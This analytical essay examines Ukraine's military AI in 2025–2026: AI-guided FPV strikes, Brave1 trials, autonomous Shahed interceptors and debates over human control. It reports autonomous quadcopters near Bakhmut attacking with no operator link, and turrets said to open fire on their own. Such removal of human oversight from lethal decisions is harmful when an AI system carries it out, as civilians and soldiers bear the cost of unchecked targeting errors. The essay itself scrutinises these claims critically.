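In April Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's Defence AI Center, told the Associated Press that AI was already helping Ukraine hold territory. Full integration across the battlefield might be several years away, according to the interview in Newsday.

In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. It gave no starting number, so the increase could have been from 50 strikes a month to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. The figure also doesn't show that guidance became more accurate, since ten times as many guided drones with the same hit rate would produce the same increase.

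The tenfold rise implies a rough upper limit on AI guidance's share of successful strikes in January, though not the share itself. AI-guided strikes in September could not have outnumbered all successful strikes that month. If the ministry was comparing monthly totals, and the number of successful strikes stayed about level from January to September, AI guidance accounted for at most a tenth of them in January. If the number doubled, the limit would be a fifth.

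Terminal guidance is therefore unlikely to account for most of the success Hrytseniuk described in September 2025, when it was probably no more widely used than in January. His claim could still be right for heavily jammed targets, or for AI in a broader sense that includes interceptors and target marking.

Rewards may also have affected the count. Litnarovych reported that soldiers using the new guided drones would earn extra e-Points, each worth about $242 of equipment. Two points would be worth more than the drone. This gives units an incentive to use guidance, and also to record a hit as AI-guided when the pilot did most of the steering.

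### The September 2026 trial

The ministry announced the tenfold increase together with the results of a trial it had run with Brave1. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 km, find and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

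The ministry called this its first large-scale test of automatic guidance with one scenario and clear criteria, so buyers had no common official measure at this scale while the claims of 80 per cent were circulating. The test also addressed two complaints from 2025, since the target was moving and the minimum distance was 500 metres, where a manufacturer had said FPV cameras failed. That distance is well beyond the reach of the portable jammers that protect Russian equipment.

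Six of the seven products passed, which is good evidence that working products exist but weak evidence of how often they hit. A drone with hit rate p has a probability of p²(3 − 2p) of passing by hitting at least twice in three attempts. One that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time would pass about 90 per cent of the time. If all seven products were equally good, a hit rate of about 76 per cent would best fit the result, but with so few attempts the true rate could be much lower or higher. The ministry did not publish the number of hits, the vehicle's speed or the companies' names.

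The drones in the trial were multirotors larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. CSIS had found in early 2025 that units increasingly preferred 9- and 10-inch models, so the trial may not have included some of the most common FPV drones. Larger drones can carry better cameras and computers, which may partly explain how they achieved the 500 metres.

The ministry did not mention any jamming in the trial. Taking the pilot's hands off the controls imitates one effect of jamming, the loss of steering after lock-on. In combat, if the pilot loses the picture before lock-on, the drone never reaches the stage the trial measured. The teams also knew there was a vehicle to find within 2 km. A front-line crew may have to search for one under trees, among decoys and wrecks, while Russian soldiers shoot at the drone. Measuring the hit rate in those conditions would mean counting every launch,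 including drones lost before lock-on, and having a second drone watch each strike.

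## Plans for more autonomy in 2026, and the human role

In January 2026 Hrytseniuk told dev.ua about Brave1's goals for the year. The first was to defend the sky so well with Ukrainian technology that Russia would gain nothing by launching more Shaheds. The second was autonomy, by which he meant destroying many targets without needing one person for every drone or more Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield. He began to mention a third, then said he could not discuss it.

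Terminal guidance alone cannot achieve the second aim. A pilot must still fly each guided FPV drone from launch to lock-on, so guidance may help each pilot hit more targets, but it doesn't change the ratio of people to drones. Changing that ratio requires the group control and swarming that Hrytseniuk described in 2025. Ukraine was still looking for such systems in August 2026, when its Ministry of Defence's *Grants of up to €120,000* invited developers to submit strike drones with decentralised swarm coordination and "minimal operator involvement".

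Hrytseniuk did not list the five categories of the AI competition that he mentioned to dev.ua. The closest public match is a competition announced on 4 September 2025, with up to 100 million hryvnias in total, according to dev.ua's *UAH 100 million in grant funding for AI solutions*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions* (2025) has only four items:

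- autonomous drones
- autonomous guidance modules and thermal targeting systems for interceptors
- AI for stopping guided aerial bombs
- simulators for training and testing autonomous combat systems

Counting guidance modules and thermal targeting separately gives five, which may explain his number.

Developers of such systems also need combat footage, because a neural network trained on clean test-range film may fail to recognise a muddy vehicle or a drone against cloud. The Brave1 Dataroom, launched with the American data company Palantir, lets companies train and test their models on real data from the front. In June 2026 Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, named it one of two main sources of such datasets, alongside the ministry's own Avengers initiative. His interviewer in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* said that soldiers sometimes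 withheld data because they were unsure whether they could share it, and a central platform gives companies another way to get such data.

### Why interceptors came first

Tsvok told AP (2026) that he expected wider use of autonomous interceptors in the near term, but thought a networked battlefield of coordinated weapons could take three to five years. Interceptors have an easier recognition task than drones that attack ground targets, because a Shahed in open sky has no trees covering it and no civilians beside it. Interceptors also fit Hrytseniuk's argument about cost.

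He put this argument as a rule in a May 2026 interview, TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*: defence should cost less than the enemy spends on the attack. In January he had conceded that an interceptor drone works less well than an anti-aircraft missile, but said several of them could achieve the same result. For example, if each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of destroying a Shahed, four have a 94 per cent chance. The four would cost $14,000 at the $3,500 price that DroneXL (2026) gives for one autonomous model. DroneXL's estimates for a Shahed start at $40,000, and a Patriot missile costs more than $5 million, according to TWZ.

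At those prices, an interceptor has to hit only about once in 11 launches for each kill to cost less than a Shahed. Hand-flown interceptors could also reach that rate, so the price advantage does not depend on AI. AI can add speed and reduce the number of pilots needed.

The margin is narrower against jet-powered Shaheds, which Hrytseniuk priced at $100,000 to $150,000. According to LB.ua, Brave1 required the small air-defence missiles it was funding to cost no more than $20,000 to $25,000 per launch. If a missile cost $25,000 and a Shahed $100,000, one missile in four would have to hit to break even.

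These sums leave out radars, crews and the damage a Shahed would do. An expensive missile can be worth firing if it saves a power station. So Hrytseniuk's rule is more useful for judging whether a country can keep defending itself for years than for judging a single interception.

His hope that cheap defence would discourage Russia had not come true by May 2026. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the number of Shaheds was growing by 35 per cent a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. Russia was also adapting its drones. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes jet-powered models that reach 500 to 600 km/h, and jammers that manufacturers attach to drones to defeat cheap interceptors.

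Both changes strengthen the case for autonomy. A jammer on a Shahed disrupts the interceptor's radio link at close range, as a jammer on a tank does to an FPV drone's. A jet-powered Shahed's speed also leaves the interceptor's pilot very little time. The Sting and Octopus interceptors fly at 300 to 340 km/h, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*, so they cannot catch a jet from behind. If a 300 km/h interceptor meets a 500 km/h Shahed head-on, they close the last 500 metres in just over two seconds. Six companies were working with Brave1 on head-on interception by September 2026.

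### The MaXon system

On 22 May 2026 Brave1 reported that an interceptor from MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up in the cluster, had passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region. Brave1 and the ministry said the interceptor automated 95 per cent of an interception, from launch to impact.

The system receives target tracks from Ukraine's radar network. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*, the operator follows the tracks, selects a target and orders the attack. The software then guides the interceptor to the area, identifies the Shahed, tracks it and attacks. UNITED24 Media adds that the operator can cancel the attack at any moment. Fedorov spoke of one click and DroneXL of two button presses, perhaps because DroneXL counts selecting the target and ordering the attack separately.

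The ministry did not explain how it calculated the 95 per cent figure, and its announcement does not include the number of launches or misses. The figure describes how much of the work the software does, so a system could reach it and still miss most of its targets. DroneXL dates the first confirmed combat interceptions to 8 June, more than two weeks after Brave1 reported successful trials, so the June date may refer to a later series or to Fedorov's announcement.

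That same month, Hrytseniuk told TWZ that Ukraine had hit 97 per cent of the Shaheds in a barrage of more than 1,300 over 24 hours. At that rate, about 39 of 1,300 drones would get through. He attributed the 97 per cent figure to the air defence command and declined to say how many of the Shaheds were shot down by interceptors. The figure covers every weapon Ukraine used, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure how well AI guidance works.

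Interceptors of all kinds brought down more than 3,500 Russian unmanned aircraft in May, according to a statement by commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. Hrytseniuk said they accounted for most of the Shaheds destroyed. In August, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* put their share at nearly 30 per cent of "aerial kills", which may include other types of target. None of these figures separates autonomous interceptors from those that pilots steered by hand.

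### In the loop and on the loop

Suppose radar picks up a Shahed heading for Kharkiv, and software finds an interceptor that can reach it. With a human in the loop, the software shows the operator the target and waits for a decision, so the interceptor stays on the ground if the operator is busy with another target. With a human on the loop, the software sends the interceptor while the operator watches and can cancel, so the attack goes ahead even if the operator is busy.

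| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | MaXon, as Brave1 and the ministry describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Software may suggest, a person decides | Software | Person |
| Ordering the attack | Person | Software, unless a person objects | Person |
| Flying and homing in | Software or pilot | Software | Software |
| Cancelling | Person, while the link works | Person, while the link works | Person |

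Hrytseniuk told TWZ that Ukraine sometimes keeps humans in the loop but "mostly" on the loop, because decision speed matters. He said interceptors hit Shaheds much more effectively this way, but gave no figures. His reasoning is sound for fast targets, since a jet Shahed at 500 km/h travels about 1.4 km during a ten-second wait, which can put it beyond an interceptor's reach.

His "mostly" is harder to accept as a description of interceptions in May 2026. In the same interview he described pilots controlling interceptors from distant locations, and Brave1 did not announce MaXon's combat trials until a week later. Kyiv Post reported that a representative of Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, said existing systems were based on a "primitive algorithm". Hrytseniuk may have meant only interceptors with advanced AI. He may also have used "on the loop" for any system that a person can stop, including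 one that a person has ordered to attack.

UNITED24 Media calls MaXon "human-in-the-loop" because the operator can cancel, but the power to cancel defines a human on the loop. The system combines the two, since it waits for a person before the attack and lets that person supervise afterwards.

An operator can cancel an interception only while the link works. If a Shahed's jammer cuts the link, the interceptor continues without supervision, and the only human control left is what the operator decided beforehand. This is also why an FPV pilot's choice of target matters so much when terminal guidance takes over.

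### Whether the official statements conflict

When the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced its trial of drones with automatic guidance in September 2026, it said that a human still decides whether to strike. Tsvok had told LB.ua in June that Ukraine was pursuing a human-in-the-loop approach, in which AI makes recommendations and a person makes the final decision, but Hrytseniuk had said nearly the opposite in May.

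The kind of target explains part of the difference. He was talking about Shaheds, which carry no crew, while the ministry was describing attacks on vehicles. An FPV drone that chases the wrong object may kill a civilian, while an interceptor that does so usually wastes a few thousand dollars, though it could destroy a friendly aircraft or drop wreckage on a street.

However, officials did not consistently exempt unmanned targets from human control. MaXon's operator must choose and order every attack, even against a Shahed. Brave1 told Business Insider that it wanted fully autonomous interception while "keeping humans in the loop for target control", according to Kyiv Post. In August, UNITED24 Media reported that the ministry's rules prohibited fully autonomous operation and required people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Hrytseniuk's preference for not waiting conflicts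 with such a rule. UNITED24 Media also reported that Ukraine had no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rule's scope is unclear.

Tsvok's own exception depended on who might be in the area. He said a gun turret that recognises objects can operate autonomously if the enemy is advancing from a known direction and commanders are certain that no friendly forces are there. Where civilians may be present, he said, the problem becomes how to manage that risk. Under this standard, machines would be allowed to fire at Russian soldiers on their own in some places but not in others.

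Hrytseniuk's remarks on ground robots leave the human role unclear. In the second part of the TWZ interview, *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026), Altman asked him how these robots use AI against drones. He said that all of Ukraine's combat turrets contain elements of AI, which recognise and track objects and recommend actions to the operator. He then answered "Yes" when Altman asked whether the systems find a target, work out its distance, altitude and speed, and "open fire on their own".

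The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a turret that fires on its own needs no operator to accept its recommendation, though some turrets may have both modes. Altman had asked about drones, so Hrytseniuk was not admitting that turrets fire at people automatically. But he had just said that Ukraine uses combat robots against Russian soldiers, armoured vehicles and drones, and he did not say whether the automatic mode works only against targets in the air.

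Under the ministry's standard, a person has decided on a strike if a pilot locks on to a vehicle and the software flies the drone the rest of the way. A tester at The Fourth Law, the guidance developer, made the same point to NPR in October, saying that humans select the target, although the drone flies the last 500 metres itself (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). This is also compatible with most of what Hrytseniuk said about terminal guidance.

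### Civilians, mistakes and undisclosed safeguards

In September 2025, the Radio NV interviewer put the main objection to Hrytseniuk, saying that Europeans and Americans ask how Ukraine can let AI make lethal decisions when civilians may die. The objection has a firm technical basis, because the problem of telling soldiers from civilians in drone footage remains unsolved, as Kateryna Bondar of CSIS had said. In one case, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, according to an interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, but the soldiers who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

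Even accurate software can mistake many civilians for soldiers when civilians greatly outnumber them. In a town with 100 soldiers and 1,900 civilians, software that labels 95 per cent of each group correctly would identify 95 soldiers but also label 95 civilians as soldiers, so half the people it selects for attack would be civilians. The proportion would be far lower on a stretch of front with almost no civilians, which is the reasoning behind Tsvok's turret example.

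A person who checks each target can catch such errors, but only with enough time and information. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* discusses what happens when human safeguards remain in name but there are too many targets to review and attacks are too fast to stop. An operator who supervises ten attacks during the same 20 seconds has two seconds for each. Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine.

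Hoskins's criticism applies most to operators who approve a stream of software suggestions. A pilot who finds a tank and locks on to it has initiated the attack and has less reason to defer to the software. Target marking makes the pilot more likely to defer, especially when the software draws a box around an object the pilot cannot make out.

Some drones may already have operated without any such check. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People who inspected the area afterwards with piloted drones found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. According to UNITED24 Media, his account is the only evidence of deaths from fully autonomous weapons. The account suggests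 that the technical barrier to removing the human was already low.

Testing offers limited reassurance. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warned in June that armed forces were adopting AI faster than they could test it, and that the battlefield had become a testing ground. The ministry's September trial measured whether drones hit the right vehicle, but its published criteria did not include whether they refused to attack a wrong one, such as an ambulance or a civilian car.

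Hrytseniuk replied to the Radio NV interviewer that any technology must include safeguards. According to Low, he said Ukrainian systems have protections against striking "inappropriate targets" and reduce the risk of hitting non-military locations, but he would not describe the protections. The interviewer, not Hrytseniuk, argued in the same exchange that Russians hide behind human shields.

It is reasonable for Hrytseniuk to keep the mechanism secret, since Russia could imitate whatever makes a drone abandon an attack. But he also gave no results, and he could have said how often drones struck the wrong target without revealing how the safeguards work. If the safeguards use boundaries on a map to protect non-military locations, the drone has to know where it is, which is harder when satellite navigation is jammed.

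Terminal guidance has a better defence than the one he gave. When jamming cuts the link to an unguided FPV drone, it can crash into whatever lies ahead. Software that keeps the drone pointed at a tank the pilot has chosen may reduce the danger to bystanders. Human pilots also misidentify targets, so a fair comparison needs error rates for both pilots and software, and Ukraine has published neither. This defence is much weaker when software chooses the targets.

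Attitudes within Ukraine's armed forces ranged from enthusiasm to alarm in 2026. Robert Brovdi, the drone forces commander known as Madiar, warned in September that humanity was losing control of military AI, according to 24 Канал. In July, РБК-Україна had presented LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor that takes off and pursues its target by itself, as the world's first fully autonomous drone of its kind. States were still negotiating possible rules on autonomous weapons at the UN in August and had not agreed on a legally binding instrument, according to UNITED24 Media.

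### AI, nuclear weapons and the end of large wars

Hrytseniuk told Radio NV that, in his personal view, AI is "far more powerful than even nuclear weapons in some respects". He said it could in theory make large wars impossible if it could neutralise an adversary instantly, but that much remained to be done before such capabilities were real and in wide use.

He did not say in which respects. The most plausible is that autonomous weapons are easier to use. A nuclear weapon destroys so much that a government can hardly use it to stop a tank column, whereas autonomous weapons could attack chosen targets in any number, every day. That makes AI more useful in ordinary fighting, but does not mean it would prevent wars.

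Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows the other could still strike back if attacked. Instant neutralisation would remove that ability, so whoever moved first would win. A government that feared such an attack would have a reason to strike first, or to let machines retaliate without waiting for people. Large wars might become impossible if only one country had the capability and used it only to defend itself. Hrytseniuk gave little reason to expect a monopoly, since he described a close contest with Russia and praised its engineers.

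The cheap defence he argues for is a more promising way to reach the same goal. If stopping an attack always costs much less than launching it, a rational government has less reason to start a war, and neither side has to neutralise the other instantly. But attackers also adapt. From late August 2026, Russia struck the Kyiv region almost continuously with small groups of drones, many of them jet-powered and too fast for most existing interceptors to catch.
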